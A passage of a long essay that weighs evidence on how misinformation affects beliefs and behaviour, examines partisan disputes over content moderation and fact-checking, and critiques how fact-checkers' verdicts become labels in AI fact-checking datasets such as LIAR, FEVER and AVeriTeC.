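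A fact-checking model that judged literal truth perfectly would not prevent most of the effect the study estimated. A model trained to penalise whatever lowers vaccination intentions would penalise the *Tribune* headline, but also accurate warnings about real side effects.

### Williams's argument

In *Misinformation is the symptom not the disease*, the philosopher Daniel Williams objects to the picture of falsehood as a virus that infects ordinary people and turns them into conspiracy theorists. He sets out his alternative more fully in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (Williams, 2022). He begins by asking why so many people are badly misinformed if they see little misinformation and are fairly good at spotting deception.

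Williams argues that people often want to believe things for emotional, social or material reasons, especially things that flatter their own group. But they can't simply choose to believe something. They need evidence and arguments that let them feel objective. When many people want to reach the same conclusion, pundits and media companies compete to supply the arguments, and the winners earn money, attention and status. Williams calls this a marketplace of rationalisations.

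The best suppliers rarely need to lie. Williams compares them to defence lawyers, who select and arrange facts to support a conclusion they have already chosen. This explains how someone could form false beliefs while reading almost nothing false. It also means that a platform could remove every false statement and leave the market working well.

Williams's account fits the Facebook study's finding that accurate but misleading content can matter more than falsehood. But this content may still do harm, because if people need arguments to keep believing what they want to believe, taking away the best ones should make some of them less confident. His theory therefore gives misinformation a causal role, though a smaller one than the virus metaphor implies.

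Williams has also argued that "there can't be a science of misleading content". The National Academies committee, which quotes him, accepts that misinformation is hard to measure but does not think this rules out studying it scientifically. Like the committee, Allen and Rand suggest testing whether content misleads people.

### How well the sceptics' premises hold up

Mercier and Williams both argue that mass persuasion usually fails. On Undark, Mercier cited research showing that advertising, political campaigns and religious proselytising have very small effects, and noted that many people ignore even hurricane warnings. The 1.5-point effect in the Facebook study is also small. But a small effect on each reader can add up if a headline reaches 50 million people. Sander van der Linden argued similarly about elections decided by a few percentage points. Weak persuasion is therefore a good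 reason not to worry about content that few people see, but it doesn't justify dismissing concerns about content that nearly everyone sees.

They also argue that the people who consume the most misinformation have already made up their minds. Mercier thinks that those who stormed the US Capitol in 2021 already had strong beliefs about Donald Trump and then sought out media that confirmed them. When the podcast's host asked whether earlier misinformation had helped to create those beliefs, he agreed that it had played a role "at the margin" and said the media were meeting a demand.

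Some evidence suggests that distrust precedes conspiracy beliefs. *Growing distrust may prime vaccine conspiracy beliefs* (epocrates, 2026) describes a five-year Japanese study in which people whose scepticism towards mainstream media stayed high or grew during the pandemic later held stronger vaccine conspiracy beliefs. But van der Linden and colleagues also report evidence for the reverse. In one experiment, people who read a COVID-19 conspiracy theory trusted institutions less than people who read nothing. The same researchers found that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs had lower trust two months later. A meta-analysis found that people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted what they later believed, as Williams would expect if people adopt beliefs to justify what they already do.

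Together, these studies fit the two-way model better than either of the simpler ones. The experiment is particularly important because Altay and Mercier treat mistrust as a reason misinformation appeals to people, not as something misinformation produces. But the experiment measured a short-term change, and it can't show that misinformation explains much of the mistrust in a whole country.

The sceptics have a stronger case about behaviour. The political scientist Thomas Wood, who has run several studies of corrections, told *Science* that correcting false beliefs generally does not change how people vote or whether they get vaccinated. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* cites a synthesis of meta-analyses in which the average correlation between belief and behaviour was 0.17, which means beliefs account for about 3% of the variation in behaviour.

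A correlation of 0.17 is larger than it sounds. If half of a population held a belief and half performed the matching behaviour, about 58% of believers would do so, compared with about 42% of non-believers. Some of that gap may come from a common cause, as in the example of the invented parents. A failed correction also does not prove that the original falsehood had no effect, because a correction may not restore trust that someone has already lost.

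There is little direct evidence about how misinformation affects behaviour. A review of 759 misinformation studies found that fewer than 1% looked at what participants later did. Adams (2023), in *(Why) is misinformation a problem*, calls the evidence for a direct link between misinformation and aberrant behaviour weak. Van der Linden and colleagues, who are much more worried about misinformation, describe its effects as typically very large on beliefs, modest on attitudes and small on intentions.

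A few studies do measure behaviour. According to *The gateway (mis)belief model*, misinformation about climate change made people in an experiment less likely to sign a petition against global warming, though signing a petition takes very little effort. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite a study in Italy, which found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine reduced childhood immunisation.

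In the US, by contrast, Mercier says that rejection of the MMR vaccine rose slightly after Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 paper, while doctors still believed it and the media were ignoring it. Vaccination rates did not drop when heavy media coverage came later, which is evidence against the idea that alarming news automatically frightens parents. But even by Mercier's account, a false paper reduced vaccination, probably by misleading doctors. That would be one of the indirect effects that Tay and colleagues want researchers to count.

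On American cable television, a channel's position in the line-up varies from place to place, more or less at random, and people watch a channel more when its position is convenient. Researchers can therefore compare places where a channel has a better position with places where it has a worse one, without worrying that its viewers were already more distrustful. Tay and colleagues cite a study that used this method and found that exposure to unreliable news reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. This is hard to explain by distrust alone. But the method measures the effect of the whole channel, including its opinions, its tone and the stories it left out, so it can't show how much of the effect came from false claims.

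The evidence shows that misinformation sometimes affects behaviour, but it is not strong enough to establish how much, or to support the larger claims about misinformation's effects on democracy.

### Whether the alarm does harm

If people overestimate the problem, their alarm may itself do harm. In *Higher-order misinformation*, Harris (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that the sceptics are right. He describes two ways that "higher-order misinformation", his term for misinformation about how common or influential misinformation is, could do damage.

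Overstating how many people believe a falsehood could lead more people to believe it. Harris imagines a newspaper reporting that 45% of Americans think fraud decided the 2020 election, when only a small fraction of that 45% sincerely believe it. The rest gave that answer to show loyalty to their party or contempt for the newspaper. A supporter of the losing candidate who had doubted the claim now learns that most people on the same side seem to accept it, and could reasonably treat that as evidence that the claim is true.

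It could also give people an excuse to stop listening. In another of Harris's examples, some opponents of pandemic restrictions worry about jobs and children's education, while others think that elites are plotting to dominate the community. The plot theory gets more press coverage, so people who support the restrictions conclude that their opponents are mostly conspiracy theorists and dismiss their serious objections too. Mercier thinks the crisis story appeals to people partly because it lets them blame their opponents' views on watching the wrong TV channel.

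Some evidence suggests that surveys exaggerate how many people hold false beliefs. Harris cites research in which people gave fewer false answers when they had an incentive to be accurate. In other research, survey respondents who said they had drunk bleach to fight COVID-19 also said they had died of a heart attack. Examples of AI misinformation may also exaggerate the problem. In January 2024, a robocall with a fake version of Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in a Democratic primary. The Democratic operative who commissioned it said he had wanted to draw attention to the political dangers of AI.

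Tay and colleagues, who take the harms of misinformation seriously, agree that talk about misinformation can do damage. They cite a study in which such talk reduced satisfaction with electoral democracy. But Harris offers a mostly philosophical argument and little evidence of how large these harms are. He also stresses that they depend on the alarm being exaggerated, and that underestimating misinformation does harm too.

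The argument is also in tension with the sceptics' view that people are hard to persuade. If that view is right, exaggerated news stories about misinformation should not persuade people of much either. Sceptics who think a misleading headline about vaccines has little effect need a reason to think that one about conspiracy theorists has more.

### A study that could decide between the models

Researchers can study the effects of misinformation by randomly reducing people's exposure to it, since it would be unethical to show people false medical advice and see who skips treatment. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of 20,000 Facebook and Instagram users to try to show them less misinformation. Other scientists later criticised Meta for not making clear that it had also changed its default algorithm during the experiment, a change that may have spoiled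 the comparison.

A trial could test whether misinformation causes harm or only reflects deeper problems by reducing exposure to it across whole towns, because changing one person's feed doesn't change what their friends and local media repeat. The trial would last at least a year, track vaccination through records instead of stated intentions, and measure trust repeatedly. Health services would also try to build trust in half of the towns with reduced exposure and half of the others, perhaps by offering parents longer appointments with a family doctor.

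If distrust is the common cause, vaccinations should rise only in the towns with the trust programme. If misinformation is a direct cause, reducing exposure should raise vaccinations quickly, even where trust stays the same. If influence runs both ways, reducing exposure should also raise trust, and its effect on vaccinations should grow over time.

The researchers would need to test false content separately from accurate but misleading content. Hiding accurate news from an entire town would be hard to justify, so they might add context to it instead, although this would test a weaker treatment than removal.

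Effects this small are also hard to detect. If about half of people would get vaccinated anyway, an ordinary trial would need roughly 7,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 2.3 percentage points, and about 16 million in each to detect 0.05 points. Assigning whole towns would push both numbers higher. A trial could therefore check the Facebook study's estimate for unflagged content, but it could not realistically detect the estimated average effect of flagged falsehoods.

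To study those cases, researchers would do better to recruit the heaviest consumers of misinformation, because Brendan Nyhan expects most of the harm to occur among them. Even then, they would probably miss the rarest cases. Millions of people came across "Pizzagate", the false story that Democrats were holding children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria, and one of them took a semiautomatic rifle there and fired three shots.

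## How the label became political, and whether it is applied unfairly

The Pizzagate shooting happened in December 2016, when "fake news" still mostly meant fabricated stories. Four days later Hillary Clinton, one of the targets of the Pizzagate story, called fake news an epidemic. In January 2017 President-elect Donald Trump refused a question from a CNN reporter and told him "you are fake news". He later used the phrase for coverage he disliked, true or false, and politicians in other countries copied him.

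In 2018 the British government stopped using the phrase "fake news" in official documents and adopted "misinformation" and "disinformation" instead, as did many researchers. The new words soon became political too. They cover misleading content as well as fabricated content, so applying them takes more judgement, and people tend to distrust whoever makes a judgement against them. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans "under the guise of combatting 'misinformation'".

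Some governments use the label to jail reporters. In 2014 an Egyptian court convicted three Al Jazeera journalists of spreading false news, and each spent more than a year in prison. In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years. A Siberian court gave the journalist Maria Ponomarenko six years for a post about the Russian bombing of a theatre in Mariupol where civilians were sheltering. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 34 journalists in prison on false-news charges in late 2020.

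In such cases the government is a party to the dispute and also decides what is true. A fact-checking model trained on the Russian verdicts would mark accurate war reporting as false, yet score very well when tested against those verdicts.

### Facebook's rule about a man-made virus

Democracies and private companies also judge claims wrongly or too early. The best-documented case is a rule that Facebook kept for 107 days.

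Early in the pandemic, Facebook removed only falsehoods that might cause imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19. It labelled other false claims and showed them to fewer people. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) set out this policy, and Facebook added to the notice as the policy changed. In December 2020 it began removing debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, it extended the list to further "debunked claims", including that vaccines cause autism and that COVID-19 "is man-made or manufactured". Facebook enforced the rule immediately and warned that it might remove pages, groups and accounts that kept sharing such claims.

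On 26 May 2021 Facebook announced that it would no longer remove the claim that the coronavirus was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts. President Joe Biden said the same day that US intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories, including a possible laboratory accident in China, as Cyprus Mail's *Facebook no longer removes posts calling the coronavirus man made* (2021) reported. Earlier that month, 18 scientists had published a letter in *Science* asking for a proper investigation of both natural and laboratory origins.

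Facebook had treated a contested claim as a debunked one, although nobody had shown that the claim was true either. That August, most of the intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus had not been genetically engineered. They remained split over whether the outbreak began with an infected animal or a laboratory incident.

The wording of Facebook's rule also caused trouble. As written, the rule covered only the claim that the virus was man-made, not the claim that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory. But the Associated Press described it as covering the claim that the virus "was created in a Chinese lab", and a hurried moderator could easily have confused a leaked virus with a man-made one. By then, Facebook had removed more than 16 million pieces of content under all its COVID-19 and vaccine rules, but that total doesn't show how many were about the virus's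 origin.

Facebook had also listed the origin claim with the autism claim, under the same penalty. When it withdrew the origin claim from the list, people who already distrusted the list had a reason to doubt the rest of it. A moderation model trained on that spring's removals would have learned to treat the two claims alike.

Douek observes in *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation* that regulating medical misinformation was not always so political, and expects the backlash against it to remain a theme of American politics for the foreseeable future. Part of that backlash is about who asked for the rules. In internal emails from July 2021, which a House of Representatives committee later obtained, a Facebook executive asked why the company had removed the claim that COVID-19 was man-made instead of labelling it. A colleague replied that the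 company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more, and shouldn't have done it.

### The American fight over moderation

In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration. They alleged that officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter. A district judge largely agreed and ordered officials to stop. An appeals court narrowed the order, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned it by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

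The majority in *Murthy v. Missouri* ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown a strong enough link between the government's actions and any harm to themselves. It did not rule on whether officials had broken the law. DiResta (2026) reports in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that the justices noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and that many of the district judge's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous".

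The case went back to the lower court, and then Trump took office. Two plaintiffs left the lawsuit because they had joined the government they were suing. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, now ran the National Institutes of Health, a defendant. The two sides settled on 23 March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening five platforms with punishment for leaving up protected speech. It lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is wrong, as long as they make no threat.

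Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) carried the subheading "Settlement Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". Schmitt had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general. But the decree's terms bar anyone from treating it as evidence or as an admission about any allegation in the case. DiResta argues that by 2026 the defendant wanted to lose. She has a stake, since she used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which many of the same critics accused of censorship, but the text of the decree supports her on this point. It would be equally wrong to cite the Supreme Court's ruling as proof that officials applied no improper pressure, because no court has finally decided that question.

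The Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms, helped to run the Election Integrity Partnership in 2020. The partnership tracked false rumours about the vote and reported some of them to platforms. Jacob Siegel's book *The Information State* repeats the charge that the partnership classified almost 22 million posts as "misinformation incidents", and one of the researchers he criticises replied in the Washington Free Beacon's *Letter to the Editor* (2026). The figure comes from the partnership's own report, which counted tweets connected with the rumours it had studied. The partnership sent platforms fewer than 5,000 links, and the platforms acted on about a third.

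After congressional subpoenas and lawsuits, the Observatory ended its election research in 2024, and several staff, including DiResta, left. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre and said its work on child safety would continue.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the US. He called them too politically biased and said Meta would replace them with notes written and rated by users, like those on X.

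The conflict has since moved further against the people who do this work. In April 2026 the government settled a case brought by the *Daily Wire* and the *Federalist*, two conservative outlets that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index had rated unreliable. The outlets blamed the State Department, which had supported other work by the two organisations. The court never ruled on that argument, but the settlement bars the department until 2036 from funding or promoting tools meant to downgrade or "fact-check" American media. In May the Justice Department (2026) settled another case, *Berenson v. Biden*, and in its announcement described "social media censorship" that had suppressed "wide swaths of protected speech".

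The State Department has also adopted a policy of denying or revoking visas for foreigners it considers complicit in censoring Americans. According to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition of researchers challenging the policy, it targets researchers, fact-checkers and platform safety staff, and some have cut back their work out of fear. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reported that on 14 July 2026 a federal judge suspended the policy while the case continues, ruling that the coalition was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints. The two sides then disagreed about the suspension's scope, and on 4 November the court sided with the researchers.

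### Unequal outcomes and unequal standards

Conservatives who complain of bias often point out that platforms punish them more. That is an unequal outcome, which American lawyers call disparate impact. Platforms would be applying an unequal standard, which the lawyers call disparate treatment, if they treated the same conduct differently depending on who did it.

Unequal penalties are poor evidence of unfair enforcement. Suppose 100 posts from side A and 300 from side B break a platform's rule. If the platform removes all of them, side B loses three times as many posts even though the rule was applied equally.

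| How moderators apply the rule | A's posts removed | B's posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally (half of each side's violations) | 50 | 150 |
| More harshly to A (80% of A's, 40% of B's) | 80 | 120 |
| More harshly to B (25% of A's, 75% of B's) | 25 | 225 |

Side B loses more posts in every row, even the one where the moderators favour it. If a developer wanted a moderation model to remove 50 posts from each side, the model would have to catch half of A's violations but only a sixth of B's.

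The example assumes that everyone accepts the figures of 100 and 300, but those figures depend on someone's judgement of what breaks the rule. Yang and colleagues relied on their own labels when they found far more misinformation in right-leaning images on Facebook than in left-leaning ones, and specialists in this field lean heavily to the left. A critic can reasonably ask whether the gap would remain if other people labelled the images.

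### Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the election in October 2020, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

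The team then looked at the links these users had shared before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 with the most traffic in each of three categories (mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news). To address the objection that fact-checkers lean left, they also collected ratings from a panel of ordinary people. The panel had 970 members, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* By the panel's ratings, the median Trump user had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden user. The Trump group still shared far more of them by the Republicans' ratings alone.

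The researchers also simulated a politically neutral rule, in which users run a 1% risk of suspension each time they link to a site that the balanced panel distrusts. The rule would have suspended 2.41 times as many Trump users as Biden users, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*. Using the fact-checkers' ratings instead gave equivalent results.

The simulated ratio of 2.41 depends on the risk per link that the researchers chose, so the difference between it and the actual 4.4 doesn't by itself show bias. If each bad link carries a 1% risk of suspension, someone who shares 10 has a 10% chance of being suspended and someone who shares 40 has a 33% chance, more than three times as high. If the risk is 10% per link, the chances are 65% and 99%, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

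Twitter also suspended people for other reasons. The Trump accounts were more likely to be bots, and after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Nobody outside the company knows why it suspended each user in the sample.

The simulation shows that a neutral rule could have produced a large gap, but it can't show that Twitter's actual rule was neutral. Mosleh's release says that the analyses "do not rule out the possibility of any bias". Techdirt, a blog that has long rejected accusations of anti-conservative bias, claims more than the simulation shows when it says that the deciding factor in suspensions was "sharing nonsense, not political ideology". A direct test would compare left- and right-wing users who had broken the same rules equally often, which would require Twitter's internal records.

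### What counts as a low-quality site

The New American, a conservative magazine, complained that the study apparently classed Fox News, the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* as low quality, and the left-wing site Raw Story as high quality. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the balanced panel gave the *Post* and the *Mail* relatively high ratings, and gave the lowest to sites such as Before It's News. The two magazines may be describing different sets of ratings. If so, the complaint has some merit as a criticism of the fact-checkers' ratings, but much less as a criticism of the panel's.

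The Republican-only ratings are the researchers' best answer, because a site's low score is hard to blame on left-wing bias when Republicans gave it. But people tend to distrust sites they have never heard of, so a panel may mark down an obscure site without knowing anything about its accuracy.

Mosleh's team found the same pattern in seven other datasets, which covered 2016 to 2023 and included people from 16 countries. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports it among American politicians too. Untrustworthy sites made up 5.9% of the links that Republican politicians shared in 2016–2018 and 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%. These figures come from a second list of ratings, which the researchers used to check the result they first got with NewsGuard's ratings.

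Conservatives may share more falsehoods because they see more of them, rather than because they are naturally more prone to sharing them. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) set up automated Twitter accounts that behaved identically except for the news source each one followed first. The accounts that started with conservative sources saw more low-credibility content, although the researchers found no strong or consistent political bias in Twitter's news feed. The period also matters, because in late 2020 Donald Trump was falsely claiming to have won the presidential election, and a rule against such claims was bound to affect his supporters most.

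### Flags that both sides endorse

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes instead of fact-checkers or website ratings. In Community Notes, X users write corrections to posts, and X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The researchers collected 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and estimated each post author's politics mainly from the accounts that person followed.

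| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

The paper's main finding comes from the last row. Of the posts that X's users flagged as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts, and narrowest on the economy, where they wrote 64%.

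Proposed notes alone are weak evidence, because people propose notes on opponents' posts for many reasons. For example, users proposed 1,011 notes on Biden's posts in this period, but only 13 reached helpful status. If hostile Democrats had been attaching weak notes to Republican posts, the requirement for agreement should have filtered out many of them and narrowed the gap. Instead, the Republican share rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of notes that reached helpful status. Renault and colleagues conclude that the makeup of the contributors can't explain the result.

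In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found a slight Democratic lean among raters overall but a clear Republican lean among the most active tenth. That makes it harder to dismiss the flags as the work of Democrats. The slight Democratic lean may not be real, because the team inferred raters' politics from their ratings. A rater who endorses a correction to a Republican's post counts as leaning Democratic. If Republicans do post more misleading content, a fair rater would appear to lean Democratic.

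The 2.3 is a ratio of flagged posts, though, which doesn't measure how often each side misleads. To check whether Republicans post more, Renault and colleagues drew a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", and found that Democrats posted more than Republicans. But that sample gives a post about lunch the same weight as a viral claim about vaccines. People mostly write notes on posts that get attention, so if Republicans' political posts reached more people on X in those years, they would have drawn more notes even if both sides posted falsehoods at the same rate.

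A note's failure isn't evidence that the post was accurate. Most proposed notes never gather enough agreement to be judged either helpful or unhelpful. If notes on Democrats' posts attracted fewer ratings, or ratings that were more divided, fewer of those notes would succeed, however misleading the posts were.

### Who picks the posts

Raters can judge only the notes that someone has written, so requiring agreement on each note doesn't make the choice of posts neutral. X has let users request notes since July 2024, which gives researchers some idea of which posts the writers overlook. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), people who request notes disproportionately target Democrats' posts, while note writers more often choose Republicans' posts.

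In *Request a Note* (2025), Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, including Mosleh, studied 98,685 posts that had each drawn at least five requests for a note. Writers had added notes to 54% of them. Posts by the most right-leaning users had about 11% higher odds of receiving a note than posts by the most left-leaning users, even after the researchers adjusted for topic and for how misleading OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged each post to be.

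The remaining 11% could reflect writers' politics, or real differences in accuracy that GPT-4.1 missed. It is small beside a ratio of 2.3, which suggests that writers' preferences explain only a modest part of the larger gap, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. Chuai and colleagues looked only at requested posts, and at whether anyone wrote a note, not whether X published it. They were also unable to estimate the politics of more than half of the authors.

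A better test would have politically mixed panels judge every post in a random sample of widely seen political posts, with the posters' names and parties hidden. Note writers would then have no say in which posts were judged, and comparing the panels' verdicts with X's published notes would show whose misleading posts the system misses.

Even if people agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about penalties. Appel, Pan and Roberts showed people false headlines that favoured their own party or the other one, and asked whether platforms should remove them. They found some evidence that Democrats were more willing to leave up falsehoods that helped their own side, which is an unequal standard. But they also found a large difference in principle over removal. Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely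 to call removal censorship.

In a 2023 survey described in MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*, most Republicans (65%) and Democrats (93%) said platforms should try to reduce the spread of harmful misinformation. Because of this gap, a platform that removes falsehoods evenly from both sides will still be following a policy that Democrats like much more than Republicans do.

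## Resting verdicts on experts and professional fact-checkers

Developers who need a ground truth usually take it from professional fact-checkers. Fact-checking organisations have published tens of thousands of rated verdicts, so researchers can train and test models on them without investigating the claims themselves.

### The case for deferring

In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). To establish who fired, someone has to find out where the images came from, when the first reports appeared and who was in a position to know. Few readers have the time or skill for this, and a language model without access to such work can only guess.

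Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, describes how professional fact-checkers investigate sources, look for evidence and often revise their assessments together until they agree. They then publish their reasoning, so a reader who doubts the verdict can follow the evidence and ask for a correction. This is the best argument for basing an AI system's verdicts on theirs, since a developer's private opinion or a model's own guess gives readers much less to check.

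In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) looked at 20 claims that journalists had already checked. Google searches based on the claims and on questions written by a model found useful evidence for 9 of them. With questions that people had drawn from the journalists' work, the searches would have found the right evidence for 16. Twenty claims is a tiny sample, and models now write better questions, but the gap suggests that fact-checkers contribute knowledge of what to ask as well as a rating.

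Other people who repeat the work of experts and fact-checkers also tend to reach similar judgements. Soprano found that non-experts' verdicts often match those of experts. In the study of Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election, fact-checkers' ratings of news sites gave results equivalent to those from a politically balanced panel's ratings.

### How verdicts become ground truth

Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, built the LIAR dataset from 12,836 short statements rated by the American site PolitiFact, most from 2007 to 2016. The labels follow PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "true" down to "pants on fire". To test them, Wang read a random sample of PolitiFact's reports and checked whether the analysis was convincing. Agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but investigating the claims afresh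 would have been a harder test, because anyone who has just read a well-argued report is likely to agree with it.

The FEVER dataset (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) bases its verdicts on Wikipedia instead of on journalists' judgments. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia. In a separate step, annotators marked whether Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information. Thorne and colleagues asked them to set aside their own knowledge. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because she could hold two citizenships. A FEVER label therefore records only how a claim compares with a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, which doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

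AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims from fact-checks by 50 organisations, but annotators reach their own verdicts instead of copying the ratings. One annotator reads a fact-check, turns its reasoning into questions, answers them from documents published before the claim, and proposes a verdict. The fact-check itself can't serve as evidence. A second annotator then gives a verdict after seeing only the questions and answers. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat the work, and if the verdicts still differ, AVeriTeC excludes the claim.

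The four possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The last one covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context, such as the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the Miami doctor.

AVeriTeC has the most careful procedure of the three, but it discards claims on which annotators keep disagreeing. This probably removes many contested claims, so a good score shows little about how a model handles them. The remaining claims were not all clear-cut either. When other annotators redid 100 of them, agreement on the verdicts was 0.62 on one version of kappa and 0.50 on another.

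Most of the claims are also false, because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check. Of the 500 claims that developers use for trial runs, 61% are labelled "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%. On those claims, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports scores of 53.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with no evidence to consult and 75.2% for HerO, one of the stronger fact-checking systems it lists. Newer models probably do better, but 61% is still the right baseline for judging their scores.

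Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn against using the dataset to design automated moderation. The labels reflect only the evidence the annotators found and any biases the annotators and journalists had.

### One claim from article to score

The Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi said on *Meet the Press* that, thanks to the health care law, "everybody will have lower rates", better care and easier access to it. PolitiFact found that even the study her staff cited suggested some people would pay more for insurance. PolitiFact took "everybody" to mean every person and rated the statement "false". The statement then went into the LIAR dataset.

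| Stage | What remains of PolitiFact's work |
|---|---|
| PolitiFact's article | The study, an analysis of individual states, the reading of "everybody" and the rating |
| LIAR record | The statement, details about Pelosi and the label "false" |
| Version with two labels | The statement and "false", which now also covers "barely true" and "pants on fire" |
| Model's score | One mark for matching the label, none for any other answer |

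The second row no longer contains the evidence. *Sentimental LIAR* (2020) lists the fields in a LIAR record, which include the speaker's job, state and party but not PolitiFact's reasons for its verdict. A model that correctly answers "false" may have learned that sweeping words such as "everybody" tend to go with low ratings, but it has not learned anything about insurance costs.

Wang's best model, which used the text and all the details about the speaker, matched 27.4% of the labels in the test set, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the same common label. The best model that used only the text matched 27.0%, a difference of about five of the 1,283 test statements. The scoring also gives no credit for near misses. For Pelosi's statement, "barely true" would score no higher than "true", although it is much closer to PolitiFact's view.

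Some researchers simplify the task by using only two labels. *TELLER* (2024), which presents a system for detecting fake news, merges "mostly true" into true, and "barely true" and "pants on fire" into false. This gives Pelosi's exaggeration the same label as another item in LIAR, a satirical website's story that new Republican senators had pledged to abolish food stamps. Much misleading content is also grouped with the hoaxes, because PolitiFact used "barely true" for statements that had some truth but left out critical facts.

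Between 16% and 21% of LIAR's statements are labelled "half true". A researcher who wants only two labels, true and false, must either drop these statements or count them as one or the other.

PolitiFact also rates whether politicians have changed their positions, and calls a complete reversal a "full flop". In LIAR, Wang treated "full flop" as a duplicate of "false" and merged the two labels. A politician who openly changed their mind could therefore appear in the dataset as having said something untrue.

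### The dispute over fact-checkers' methods

Developers could fix most of those problems by keeping more of what the fact-checker wrote. But in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that the verdicts themselves rest on poor methods.

One complaint is that fact-checkers choose statements that seem interesting or doubtful, so a tally of someone's ratings does not show how often that person says false things. LIAR includes such a tally, which Wang calls a speaker's "credit history". For Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate in 2012, it lists 19 "pants on fire" ratings, 32 "false", 34 "barely true", 58 "half true" and 33 "mostly true". This tally depends partly on which of his statements PolitiFact decided to check, so it does not measure his honesty alone. A model that relied on it would mark down a claim because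 of who made it.

Uscinski and Butler also objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and that they rate predictions about events that have not happened. Both objections apply to Pelosi's sentence, which makes three predictions, about cost, quality and access. The explanation of the rating that Wang reproduces deals only with cost. Someone who rated each prediction separately might have reached a different verdict on access, especially if they took a politician's "everybody" to mean "most people".

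PolitiFact can reasonably reply that she said "everybody", but an equally literal reading of the *Tribune* headline would find it accurate. A dataset that mixes literal verdicts with verdicts on what a statement implies will train a model on two standards, and the labels won't show which one applies.

Michelle Amazeen defended fact-checking in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). She argued that different fact-checkers who examine the same claim usually reach the same conclusion, which would be surprising if their methods were as arbitrary as the critics suggested. She also stressed that fact-checking benefits the public. Uscinski answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well as shared access to the truth.

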